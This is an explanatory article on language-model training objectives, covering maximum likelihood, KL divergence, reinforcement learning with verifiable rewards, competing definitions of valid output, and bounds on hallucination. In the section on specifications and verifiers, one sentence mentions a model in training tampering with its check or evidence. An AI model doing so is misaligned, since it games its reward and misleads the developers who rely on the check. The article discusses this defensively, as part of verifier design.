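# Training objectives for language models beyond maximum likelihood, and the problem of defining valid output

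## How maximum likelihood trains a language model

A language model is a computer program that gives every possible piece of text a probability and can write new text by drawing from those probabilities. Developers begin training the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by collecting an enormous body of existing text and adjusting each model to make that text as probable as they can, a procedure statisticians call maximum likelihood.

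Maximum likelihood does not account for whether the training text is correct. It gives false sentences and proofs with gaps the same weight as true sentences and complete proofs. Researchers have therefore proposed replacing or supplementing it with altered versions of the objective, likelihood restricted to a set of acceptable outputs, further training on correct answers, and rewards from programs that check the model's output. All of these require someone to define valid output, which is often harder than writing the new objective.

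### Tokens and next-token probabilities

A model works with tokens, which are short chunks of text, often whole words and sometimes fragments. The usual way to choose them is byte-pair encoding, which *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates on the string *abcababc*. The algorithm finds the most frequent neighbouring pair, *ab*, and replaces it with a new symbol *d*, which leaves *dcddc*. The most frequent pair is now *dc*, and replacing it with *e* leaves *ede*. This shortens the string from eight symbols to three but increases the vocabulary from three symbols to five. On a large collection of internet text, the same procedure yields tens of thousands of tokens, and most common words become single tokens.

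The probability of a whole text is a product of next-token probabilities, each one conditional on everything that came before:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This factorisation is the chain rule of probability and involves no approximation. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 in turn, the probability of the text is their product, 0.09. The factorisation makes the problem manageable. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, counts roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens for a vocabulary of 50,000, far too many to list their probabilities, but the network only has to produce 50,000 numbers at a time. It computes a score for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Since softmax never returns exactly zero,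 every string of tokens, including nonsense, has some probability.

To generate text by sampling, the program works through the same product from left to right. At each position, it draws one token at random according to the tokens' probabilities, appends it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next position. Aboulalaâ compares each draw to throwing a dart at a line divided into one piece per token, where each piece's length is the token's probability.

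Deployed systems usually adjust the model's token probabilities before sampling. The temperature setting either shifts probability toward the most likely tokens or evens out the probabilities. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to some threshold, such as 0.95. Without such a cutoff, if implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at every position, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one. Both settings change the output without changing the trained model, so the validity rate, meaning the probability that a sampled output is valid, depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

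### Log-loss and the two directions of KL divergence

The log-loss measures how poorly the model fits the training texts. It is the average, over those texts, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives each one. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so each token contributes its own term. With natural logarithms, the text of probability 0.09 has a log-loss of 2.41, of which its three tokens contribute 0.69, 1.61 and 0.11. A token to which the model had given a probability of one in a thousand would add 6.9. The training program computes the loss on a small batch of texts, adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower it, and repeats the process with the next batch. During training, the model predicts each token from the real preceding text, not from its own output.

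Minimising log-loss also minimises a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. Write p(x) for the share of the training set that consists of text x, and q(x) for the probability that the model gives it. The log-loss is then −Σ p(x) log q(x), and

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)] = −Σ p(x) log q(x) + Σ p(x) log p(x)

= log-loss − H(p)

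The entropy of the data, H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), does not depend on the model, so any change to the model that lowers the log-loss lowers the divergence by the same amount.

Maximum likelihood trains a model to match the frequencies in its corpus. *Efficient Training of Language Models with Compact and Consistent Next Token Distributions* (Sathe and Sarawagi, 2024) gives the example of "The United", which a corpus continues in several ways. As training converges, the model's probability for each continuation should approach the fraction of occurrences of "The United" that it follows in the corpus. A high probability means "typical, not correct", as Aboulalaâ puts it.

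KL divergence is not symmetric. The version above, from the data to the model, is the forward direction, and it averages over texts in the data. It would be infinite if the model assigned zero probability to even one training text, but text outside the data contributes no term. *Stability as a Liability* (2026) states as a lemma that maximum likelihood places no direct constraint on the model where the data has no probability. There is an indirect constraint, because probabilities sum to one. Any probability added to other strings must come from somewhere, and the loss rises if it comes from the training texts. This is the only pressure against false strings, and it applies equally to true strings missing from the corpus.

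The reverse direction, KL(q ‖ p), averages over the model's own outputs. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) notes that it is infinite if the model gives any probability to something the target gives none. Reverse KL penalises omissions only lightly. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, works out an exact case in which the target distribution is a mixture of separate clusters and the model can match only one at a time. Matching a cluster that holds a share w of the probability gives a reverse divergence of −log w, so the minimum is at the largest cluster, and missing the others adds no separate penalty. Forward KL is usually called mode-covering, and can leave a model of limited capacity spread too thinly, while reverse KL is called mode-seeking (*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, 2026).

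Pretraining with reverse KL might keep false text out, but it faces two obstacles. Computing the reverse divergence requires p(x) for whatever the model writes, and developers have only samples from p. Baptista and colleagues give this as a practical reason for using the forward direction. Worse, if p is simply the training set, any new sentence has p(x) = 0, and a model that wrote one would incur an infinite penalty. Forward KL allows sentences that nobody has written yet. Aboulalaâ attributes the ability to generate new valid text to this permissiveness, combined with a network that cannot raise the probability of one text without also raising that of similar ones. The same combination also allows the model to generate false sentences.

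### A worked example with three strings

Suppose that exactly three strings are valid and that each makes up a third of the training data. A fourth string is false and never appears in the data. Model A assigns probability 0.3 to each valid string and 0.1 to the false one. Model B assigns 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to the valid strings and 0 to the false one. The table also includes a model that matches the data exactly and one that always produces the same valid string.

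| Model | Valid strings | False string | Log-loss | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Validity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.11 | infinite | 90% |
| B | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 1.61 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 100% |
| Exact match | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 | 1.10 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| One string only | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | infinite | infinite | 1.10 | 100% |

Maximum likelihood selects A over B, although one in ten of A's outputs is false and none of B's are. A's log-loss is −log 0.3, or 1.20, and B's is the average of −log 0.8, −log 0.1 and −log 0.1, or 1.61. Compared with a perfect fit, A's log-loss is only 0.11 higher because of the false string, while B's is 0.51 higher because it spreads its probability unevenly over strings that are all valid. A model that gave each valid string 0.2 and the false one 0.4 would have the same log-loss as B, with four in ten of its outputs false.

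Log-loss behaves this way because it is a local score, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the text that actually occurred. Aboulalaâ points out that, up to rescaling, log-loss is the only local score that the true distribution alone optimises. Locality is convenient because it lets the loss split into next-token terms. But it also means that A's loss would still be 1.20 if the tenth of its probability that goes to a false string went to a fourth true string instead.

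The exact match has the lowest log-loss in the table and never errs, so the example does not show that maximum likelihood favours falsehood. The conflict arises among imperfect models, but all trained models are imperfect because, as Aboulalaâ notes, the true distribution generally lies outside the family that the network can represent. The example is also idealised, since softmax would give the false string a tiny probability under B, and the data contains no errors, unlike any real corpus.

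### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Developers train a modern language model in stages, and only some of the stages use likelihood. Pretraining is the largest and consists entirely of minimising log loss on general text. Baptista and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3 models were pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens. This stage produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a base model may respond to the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with further questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Those questions are a plausible continuation if the prompt comes from a list of quiz questions.

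Developers next fine-tune the model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses, typically counting the loss only on the response tokens. Lambert describes the loss function as the same one that pretraining uses. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) confirms this, using the same algebra as before to show that fine-tuning minimises the forward KL from the demonstrated responses to the model's responses, averaged over prompts. If the people who write the demonstrations are careful, the model learns from better text, but training updates the parameters by the same rule whether a demonstration is right or wrong.

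Reinforcement learning replaces the objective. The model receives a prompt and samples one or more responses, a program or another model assigns each response a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-reward responses more probable. The algorithm tries to raise the expected reward, which is the average reward over a very large number of sampled responses. It equals Σ q(y) r(y), the probability of each response multiplied by its reward and summed over all responses. When the reward is 1 for a valid response and 0 for any other, the expected reward is the validity rate. Model A then scores 0.9 and model B scores 1, which reverses their ranking by likelihood.

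As Baptista and colleagues observe, reinforcement learning differs in practice from pretraining and fine-tuning because it requires the model to generate text during training. It can therefore penalize a false string that the model tends to produce, provided that the reward detects the falsehood.

Expected reward does not distinguish between B, the exact match and the model with only one string, which all score 1 in the table. If one response earns even slightly more than the rest, a model maximizes expected reward by producing that response every time, as *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) calls this distribution collapse and argues that it is a fault of the objective itself. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a model that could write only the single best text. The common remedy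 is to subtract a penalty, β · KL(q ‖ q₀), where q is the model being trained, q₀ is the model before this stage and β sets the strength. Because q comes first, the penalty is a reverse KL, which discourages outputs that the earlier model would rarely produce.

Rewards come from two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's choices between pairs of responses and train a separate reward model to predict those choices. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a verifier checks the response automatically, for instance by comparing its final answer with the known one. Lambert's account of published recipes shows how the mix of training data and methods has changed. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used about 10,000 demonstrations, comparisons on 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.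 The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 (2024) used about a million demonstrations, a million preference pairs, and then RLVR on some 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU hours on reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1, compared with 2.8 million on pretraining the base model. Lambert reports that the compute used in the stages after pretraining has grown dramatically since.

Several of the 2026 recipes that Lambert describes add a stage that fits neither description. Developers first train specialist models, largely by reinforcement learning, and then merge their skills into one student through on-policy distillation. The student writes a response, and training corrects the student using the probabilities that a specialist, acting as its teacher, assigns to that response. Kimi K3 used nine teachers, and DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten. Huang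 and colleagues show that the basic form of this objective is a reverse KL from the student to the teacher. Pretraining cannot use reverse KL because a collection of documents does not supply a probability for any text the model writes, but a teacher model does. The student still learns to match a distribution, so a false answer still scores well if the teacher gives it a high probability.

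## What counts as a valid output

The three-string example started with strings already sorted into valid and false. For real text, that sorting is the hard part, and researchers who build objectives around validity have defined it in several incompatible ways.

### Competing definitions

The simplest definition treats valid outputs as a fixed set. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) defines V as the subset of valid strings within the set X of all possible strings. The validity rate of a model q is q(V). In one of the paper's examples, V contains every formula that compiles in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The paper assumes that all the real data lies in V, but V can also contain strings whose true probability is zero, such as a formula that compiles but that nobody would ever write.

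Whether a response is valid can depend on the prompt, which a fixed set of valid outputs cannot account for. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) divides plausible strings into valid strings and errors, then gives each prompt c its own set V_c of valid responses. For example, "her mind" is a valid completion of "She lost it and was completely out of" but an error after "He lost it and was completely out of", while the reverse is true of "his mind". The paper's theorems hold however one separates valid strings from errors, so they are general but do not help decide which strings are valid.

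Another approach defines validity by the true distribution. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) count a string as coherent exactly when it is in the distribution's support, meaning it has positive probability. This works in their experiments because they built the distribution themselves. In one task, each training string names two children and their shared parent in a hidden graph, and a new string is valid if the graph contains both links. The definition works badly for human writing. People write false sentences, so the support of human text includes falsehoods, and it may leave out a correct proof that nobody was going to write.

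*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows when a demonstrator's support, the set of answers they might give, can safely substitute for the real reward. It defines an artificial reward of 1 for any answer in that set and 0 for any other. If the demonstrator always gives the best possible answers, a model whose average artificial reward is at least 1 − ε also comes within ε of the best achievable real reward. The substitute is too narrow, though, because a perfect answer that this demonstrator would never give gets an artificial reward of 0.

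One definition starts from a score r(x, y) between 0 and 1 for answer y to question x. "Correct" should mean a "full credit complete answer", not merely a "logically true" one. For a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the valid set contains every completely correct solution text. The set is enormous because solutions can differ in approach, wording and punctuation, but a contestant needs to write only one of them.

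Defining a valid set also requires choosing between listing its members and stating a rule. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models short lists of words and rules such as "contains a double letter". They measured accuracy by F1, which combines wrong inclusions and omissions into a score of at most 1. Across models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 when the model judged one word at a time, but only from 0.26 to 0.48 when it wrote out the whole set. The same models scored about 0.99 when asked to write the rule as a short program. These models answered without reasoning first. For GPT-5.1, reasoning cut the gap between judging and listing from 0.26 to 0.01.

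Listing the valid outputs is still risky when no short rule defines them, as with synonyms or the acceptable wordings of an answer. The most common error is leaving out a valid entry, which is also the hardest error to notice. Models reviewing such lists caught deliberately added wrong entries six to seven times as often as deliberate omissions.

### How validity differs from truth, probability and grounding

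In logic, an argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. "All fish can sing, a trout is a fish, therefore a trout can sing" is valid but not sound, because soundness also requires true premises. Most standards for language models would count this argument as an error if a user had asked about trout. The logical definition still matters because a proof checker enforces something close to it. The checker verifies that a conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions, but it cannot check whether those were the right ones.

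A text's probability doesn't show whether it is valid. High probability means only that the text is typical, and any particular correct proof of several pages has a tiny probability because it is long.

Grounding is closer to validity, and people often confuse the two. Some researchers define a hallucination as output without a basis in the training data or the prompt, while Kalai and colleagues define it as a plausible falsehood. Their main result covers both definitions, but only because they assume error-free training data, in which a factual error cannot have a basis. Real corpora contain errors, so a model can repeat a myth from its training data and be wrong despite having a basis for its answer. A model can also be right without a basis, as when it correctly adds two numbers whose sum appears nowhere in the corpus.

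Quality also requires more than validity, since a pun can work and still be dull. Nagarajan and colleagues distinguish coherence from originality and diversity, and they chose artificial tasks partly because evaluations of real creative work are subjective.

### Hard cases

The table applies four of the definitions to awkward outputs. The fixed set here contains formulas that compile and, for other text, true statements. A response is error-free if it contains no falsehoods, given the prompt. The table omits graded scores because any of these outputs could receive any score between 0 and 1.

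| Output | Fixed set | Error-free response | Support of human writing | Full-credit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A formula that compiles but means nothing, when the user wanted the area of a circle | Valid | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| A link to a page that does not exist, in a draft encyclopedia article | One ruling for all uses | Depends on the prompt | Valid, since editors leave such links | Depends on the prompt |
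| A right answer reached by wrong steps | Invalid if the steps are visible | Invalid if the steps are visible | Valid, since students do this | Invalid |
| A true but useless reply | Valid | Valid | Valid | Invalid |
| "I don't know" | Valid if true | Valid | Valid | Usually invalid |
| A false sentence in a novel | Invalid | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| A fact that was true five years ago | No stable verdict | Invalid, if the date is known | Valid, since older texts state it | Invalid, if the date is known |

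Almost any text is in the support of human writing, the set of texts a person might write, so the support is a poor standard for a model meant to give correct answers. Accepting only outputs that would earn full credit is the strictest standard and the closest to what users want, but the hardest to implement as a program.

Problems like the meaningless formula also arise in practical use. TLA+ is a language in which engineers describe how a computer system may behave over time. In *TLA+-Bench* (2026), every model tested produced TLA+ that parses far more often than TLA+ that is correct. One output describing an hour clock parsed, but it introduced a constant to which the test configuration assigned no value, and it named its main formula *Spec* where the configuration expected *HC*. A human reader might accept the different name, so "correct" here means correct relative to a particular set-up.

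Hanneke and colleagues discuss a neural network that was trained on Wikipedia's markup and produced links to "Vatican Oriolean Diet" and "Style Mark Romanians". They could not tell by looking whether Wikipedia had such pages. Wikipedia displays links to missing pages in red, and editors sometimes add them on purpose to mark articles that someone should write. If red links count as valid output, the model should learn what kind of phrase plausibly goes inside the brackets. Otherwise, it may do better to memorise the links it has seen and produce only those.

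A solution can reach the correct answer through wrong steps. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same method turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. A verifier that checks only the final answer accepts the first solution. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the developer wanted a correct answer or a valid method.

A reply can be true but useless. Someone who asks for a colleague's date of birth learns nothing from "it falls within the calendar year". At least one standard in use, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), rules out some replies of this kind. It sets out how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and it treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty, along with technically true statements that create a false impression.

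"I don't know" exposes a weakness in any standard that consists only of avoiding errors. Kalai and colleagues include it among the valid responses, and they point out that a model which gives no other answer never errs. Its validity rate is 100% and it is worthless as a source of information, so a validity requirement needs some second requirement beside it. (Many benchmarks go to the other extreme and give the reply no credit, a practice that the next section takes up.)

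The novel is an easier case if the prompt makes the situation clear. Anthropic distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know are not the speaker's own views, and applies its honesty standard only to sincere ones. A false sentence in a role-play that the user requested is therefore acceptable. An explanation of what a tarot card means is also acceptable without comment on whether tarot can predict anything, because the context shows that the answer stays within the practice.

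Any definition of valid output based only on the text fails when facts change. Kalai and colleagues concede a similar limitation. If a user asks about phones, meaning land lines, and the model answers about mobile phones, the error can't be detected from the prompt and response alone. They suggest extending the theory with hidden context that a judge could see and the model could not. The date can be part of that hidden context, since "Who is the prime minister?" has a permanent set of correct answers only when a date is attached. Putting the date into the prompt fixes the definition, although the model may still have learned mostly from older pages that give an outdated answer in the present tense.

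### Intended standard, specification and verifier

People who agree about the hard cases still have to write their standard down and build something to apply it. The intended standard is what they want, the specification is the criterion they write, and the verifier is the program or model that judges outputs. Any of the three can be flawed even if the other two are sound.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap between standard and specification with a sorting program. The requirement is to sort a list, but the specification states only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this specification, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. The verifier can correctly prove that the program meets the specification. The specification should also have required the output to contain the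 same items as the input.

One test collection includes 182 pairs of an English requirement and a formal contract that doesn't match it. The contracts are written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and every pair was designed to pass verification despite the mismatch. In one pair, the requirement is to remove the first element of an array, but the contract describes removing the last.

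Such mismatches are common when language models write the specification. A hardware study in *FCP* (2026) found that only 45% of well-formed formal statements matched the intended reading of the request. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), models wrote specifications for real software issues, and 49.2% of attempts in one run passed a full audit. The verifier had accepted one rejected specification even though it merged two kinds of error into a single result and did not constrain the output text. The difference between the errors was central to the issue.

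*SWE-Proof* describes faithfulness to the issue as the one property "no machine can decide", because it concerns what the specification leaves out, not whether it is consistent. This is true of proof, but models can often detect unfaithful specifications. Amster and colleagues have one model translate the formal statement back into plain English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compare the translation with the requirement. This method scores 88% to 93% across four formal languages, where the score is the average of the share of faithful statements it accepts and the share of faulty ones it rejects. A single model that sees both the requirement and the formal statement scores 80% to 84%, perhaps because reading "sort a list" first biases it toward interpreting the formal statement as sorting.

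A check can give the wrong verdict even when its specification is adequate. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes an adequate specification from two further conditions, execution reliability and verifier integrity. Execution reliability means that the check ran as intended. If a test server crashes and the training program records a reward of 0, a good answer counts as wrong. Verifier integrity means that the model in training cannot tamper with the check or its evidence. A verifier can also be stricter than its specification. Chen and colleagues found that language models writing tests from a description of a program often added requirements that were not in the description, so the tests rejected most correct programs.

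The distinction matters for repairs. Engineers can fix a crashing server or protect a test file without asking anyone what the task means. To fix an inadequate specification, they have to go back to the people who wanted the task done, who may disagree about what it means.

### Who sets the standard

Social scientists have long had to measure contested things such as democracy or media bias. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating language models is the same kind of problem. They borrow a framework that separates a broad concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that apply the definition, and the resulting measurements. The first three correspond roughly to the intended standard, the specification and the verifier.

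The running example is text that demeans social groups. The evaluator first chooses which groups to consider and a working definition, then lists observable patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Writing instructions for annotators or training a classifier comes only after these steps. The choice of annotators is contestable, because sociolinguists know the patterns, members of the groups know what it is like to be a target, and crowdworkers cost little to hire.

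The reasons for writing down the definition of valid output separately from the classifier are partly political. Most users, policymakers and members of the affected groups can dispute the definition only if it is written down. If it exists only inside the classifier, the engineers who built the classifier decide what counts as valid without anyone else noticing.

The developer of a commercial model usually has the main say in which outputs are valid, but operators and users can decide some of it. Anthropic lets operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, restrict it to certain tasks or have it decline certain questions, but not have it deceive users in ways that would harm them. Users can set up fictions. A refusal that is right in one product may therefore be wrong in another, so the prompt in V_c has to include the operator's instructions as well as the user's question.

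Competent judges can still disagree. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies rating tasks for which more than one verdict is reasonable, such as whether a comment is toxic. Evaluators usually make each rater choose one answer, combine the answers into a single label, and treat that label as the truth. This mixes careless mistakes, real differences of interpretation, and the arbitrary choices of raters who found both answers reasonable.

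Forcing raters to choose one label can change the result even when their opinions stay the same. Suppose that, of 100 raters, 40 think only "toxic" is a reasonable label for a comment, and 60 think "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable. If those 60 all pick "not toxic" when they must choose, "toxic" gets 40% of the vote and the comment passes as harmless under a majority rule. If the raters may instead tick every label they find reasonable, all 100 tick "toxic" and only 60 tick "not toxic".

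Allowing for more than one reasonable answer can change which automated judge a developer chooses. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial language models as judges of toxicity, and the one selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. Their method accounts for disagreement among raters, but someone still has to decide what share of raters must find a comment toxic for it to count as toxic. They call that cutoff a policy determination.

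### Whether a yes-or-no notion survives

A binary notion of validity has practical advantages. With rewards of only 1 and 0, a developer can demand a validity rate of nearly 1 without deciding how heavily to penalize a small flaw. Binary validity is also easy to audit. Hanneke and colleagues note that the number of checks needed to confirm a low rate of invalid output grows only in inverse proportion to that rate. If at least 1% of a model's outputs were invalid, the chance of drawing 299 valid samples in a row would be under 5%, so such a result is good evidence that the invalid rate is below 1%.

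Joshi and colleagues begin by treating answers as either right or wrong because this makes the proofs simpler, but their main guarantee covers any score between 0 and 1. Clear theory is therefore a weaker reason to define validity as right or wrong than it might seem.

A binary notion of validity works worst for long outputs. Kalai and colleagues count a biography as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, though they acknowledge that degrees of error would be more natural. If each sentence of a 100-sentence biography independently had a 99% chance of being correct, only 37% of such biographies would be valid. A biography with one wrong date would count the same as one that was entirely invented, so a reward based on this classification would not favor the first. Kalai and colleagues also call the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", though still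 an improvement on the "false dichotomy" of right and wrong.

Averaging graded scores hides how a model fails. A model that scores 0.9 on every answer has the same average as one that scores 1 on nine answers out of ten and 0 on the other. The first might leave out a minor detail each time, while the second might give dangerous advice to one user in ten. Graded scores also don't remove the need for a yes-or-no judgment, because a company must either show a response or block it. Someone still has to pick a cutoff for each use, even where the text itself has no sharp line between valid and invalid.

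A yes-or-no test of validity works best when the question is narrow. Nagarajan and colleagues test only whether a string obeys the rules of the task, and measure separately whether it repeats the training data or another output. An evaluator can do something similar with a biography by judging each factual claim separately and reporting the share that are true. This turns yes-or-no verdicts into a graded score, although a simple count treats a wrong middle name and an invented criminal conviction as equally serious.

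## Why models trained on correct text still produce errors

Even if everyone agrees on which outputs are valid and the training text contains no errors, the base model will probably still write false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often, by comparing writing valid text with judging whether a given text is valid. A calibrated model that rarely wrote errors could also be used to tell errors from valid text, so where nobody can learn to tell them apart, a calibrated model has to write errors.

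### From writing text to judging it

In the judging task, called Is-It-Valid, a classifier labels each string as valid or an error. Half of the strings come from the training distribution p, which by assumption produces only valid ones. The other half are drawn uniformly at random from the set E of plausible errors. The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the share of strings that the classifier labels incorrectly, which is one half on average for random guessing.

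Any language model can serve as such a classifier. Write q(x) for the probability that the model gives string x, and |E| for the number of errors. The rule is to label x valid if q(x) is above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. (A model that spread all its probability evenly over the errors would give each of them exactly 1/|E|.) The theorem states that for every base model,

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

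Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, which is one minus the validity rate, and |V| is the number of valid strings. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training data that does.

The proof handles wrongly accepted errors and wrongly rejected valid strings separately. If the classifier accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. The same error appears in the judging task with probability 1/(2|E|). Each accepted error therefore adds more than twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate, which explains the factor of 2.

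Let p(B) be the share of the training data made up of strings at or below the threshold. These training strings are all valid, but the classifier rejects them, which adds p(B)/2 to the misclassification rate. By the definition of δ, the model gives strings at or below the threshold a total probability of at least p(B) − δ. At most |V| of these strings are valid, each with probability at most 1/|E|, so valid strings account for at most |V|/|E| of the total. The rest, at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, is the probability of errors. Adding the results for strings above the threshold and for those at or below it gives the bound.

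For example, a model with no information about a person's birthday might assign each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Because 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364, the classifier rejects every date, including the correct one, so err_iiv is ½. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the model's true error rate is 364/365, both of which round to 99.73%.

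The term δ lets a model that always answers "I don't know" escape the bound. If the training text always gives a date, all of this model's output lies above the threshold and none of the training data does, so δ equals 1 and the right-hand side falls below zero. The bound is also uninformative when valid strings are not much rarer than errors. In the earlier example with three valid strings and one false one, |V|/|E| is 3, which again makes the right-hand side negative.

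Kalai and colleagues extend the result to prompts by replacing |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt. One prompt with many valid answers and another with few possible errors are enough to make this ratio large, so the theorem is most useful when applied to one type of question at a time.

### Why training makes δ small

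A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%, and likewise for every other forecast probability. A small δ is a much weaker condition because it involves only one threshold, and even a model that gives every string the same probability meets it.

Maximum likelihood pushes δ towards zero. Suppose strings above the threshold make up 60% of the model's output but 50% of the training data, so that δ is 0.1. Scaling down the probabilities of those strings by a common factor and renormalising lowers the log-loss, at an initial rate of exactly δ. So if the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment, a model with a sizeable δ has not reached a minimum of the log-loss.

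When δ and |V|/|E| are both small, the error rate is at least about twice the misclassification rate. Misclassification can be high either because the model class is too simple to fit the rule or because there is no rule to learn. The first case belongs with objectives built on a set of valid outputs.

### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays are close to a pure case of facts without a rule. Kalai and colleagues model them by supposing that each question has one correct answer, drawn uniformly at random and independently of all the others. The training data contains N examples, each of which gives either the correct answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that receive an answer exactly once in the data, divided by N. Whatever the training algorithm, with probability at least 99%,

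err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. They summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms can matter, however. For a calibrated model and a singleton rate of 20%, the floor is about 18% with 100 million examples but only about 8% with one million.

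The share of statements whose fact appears only once in the training data estimates how much is missing from the data altogether. The model won't necessarily get those facts wrong, since it may well have memorised them. I. J. Good published this method of estimation in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Suppose that of ten birthday statements, five are about Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and two are about private citizens mentioned once each. Removing one statement at random has a two in ten chance of removing its fact from the collection. The chance that the next statement to arrive is about somebody new should be about the same.

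Training cannot help a model give the correct birthdays of people missing from the data. The proof illustrates this by treating those birthdays as if they were drawn after training, since the model's output would be the same either way.

The model could say "I don't know" about all of these people, but a calibrated model does so only about as often as its training text does. If that text answers 90% of such questions, the model also answers about 90% of them and has to invent the dates. Adding more admissions of ignorance to the corpus reduces the number of invented dates only to the extent that it reduces the share of questions answered. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm that nearly achieves the minimum error rate. It memorises every answer it has seen. On unseen questions, it abstains at the rate found in the data and otherwise picks a date at random.

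Kalai and Vempala (2024), two of the same authors, first presented the bound in a 2023 preprint, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. That version did not include prompts or allow "I don't know" as a response. Its example of a typical fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A model that predicts text well should assign a reasonable probability to many sentences like this, and nearly all of the ones it made up would be false. If half of all such posts appear only once in the data, a calibrated model should make up about half of the ones it writes.

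Kalai and Vempala note that their theorem does not cover some kinds of facts. Arithmetic follows rules, so a model can get unseen sums right. References to books and articles usually appear many times, in bibliographies, catalogues and authors' web pages, so few are missing from a large corpus. The theorem therefore does not explain invented citations, which were among the most notorious errors of early chatbots. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

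### How much rests on the premises

The assumption that the training data is error-free is the least worrying, because it makes the model's task easier. Kalai and colleagues expect the falsehoods in real corpora to raise error rates further, although they do not prove this.

Calibration matters more, because a developer can give it up. Kalai and colleagues say that errors are inevitable only for base models. A program that answered questions from a fixed table, used a calculator for arithmetic, and said "I don't know" to everything else would never err, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of text. Some evidence suggests the same trade-off occurs in practice. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, though Kalai and Vempala note that this differs from calibration over the facts a model generates.

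Das and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent errors. Working in Kalai and Vempala's framework, they replace calibration with a simpler property called innovation, which means that the model gives some probability to statements outside its training data. Calibration implies innovation whenever enough facts are missing from the data. Innovation in turn implies errors with high probability, and a model that makes errors must be innovating, because the training data contains no errors. An uncalibrated model can therefore avoid errors only if it stops making new statements.

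Das and Srivastava's bound also remains informative as the corpus grows. Under the same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough, which left open the possibility that more data would solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala could rule this out only by adding an assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts, which Das and Srivastava do not need.

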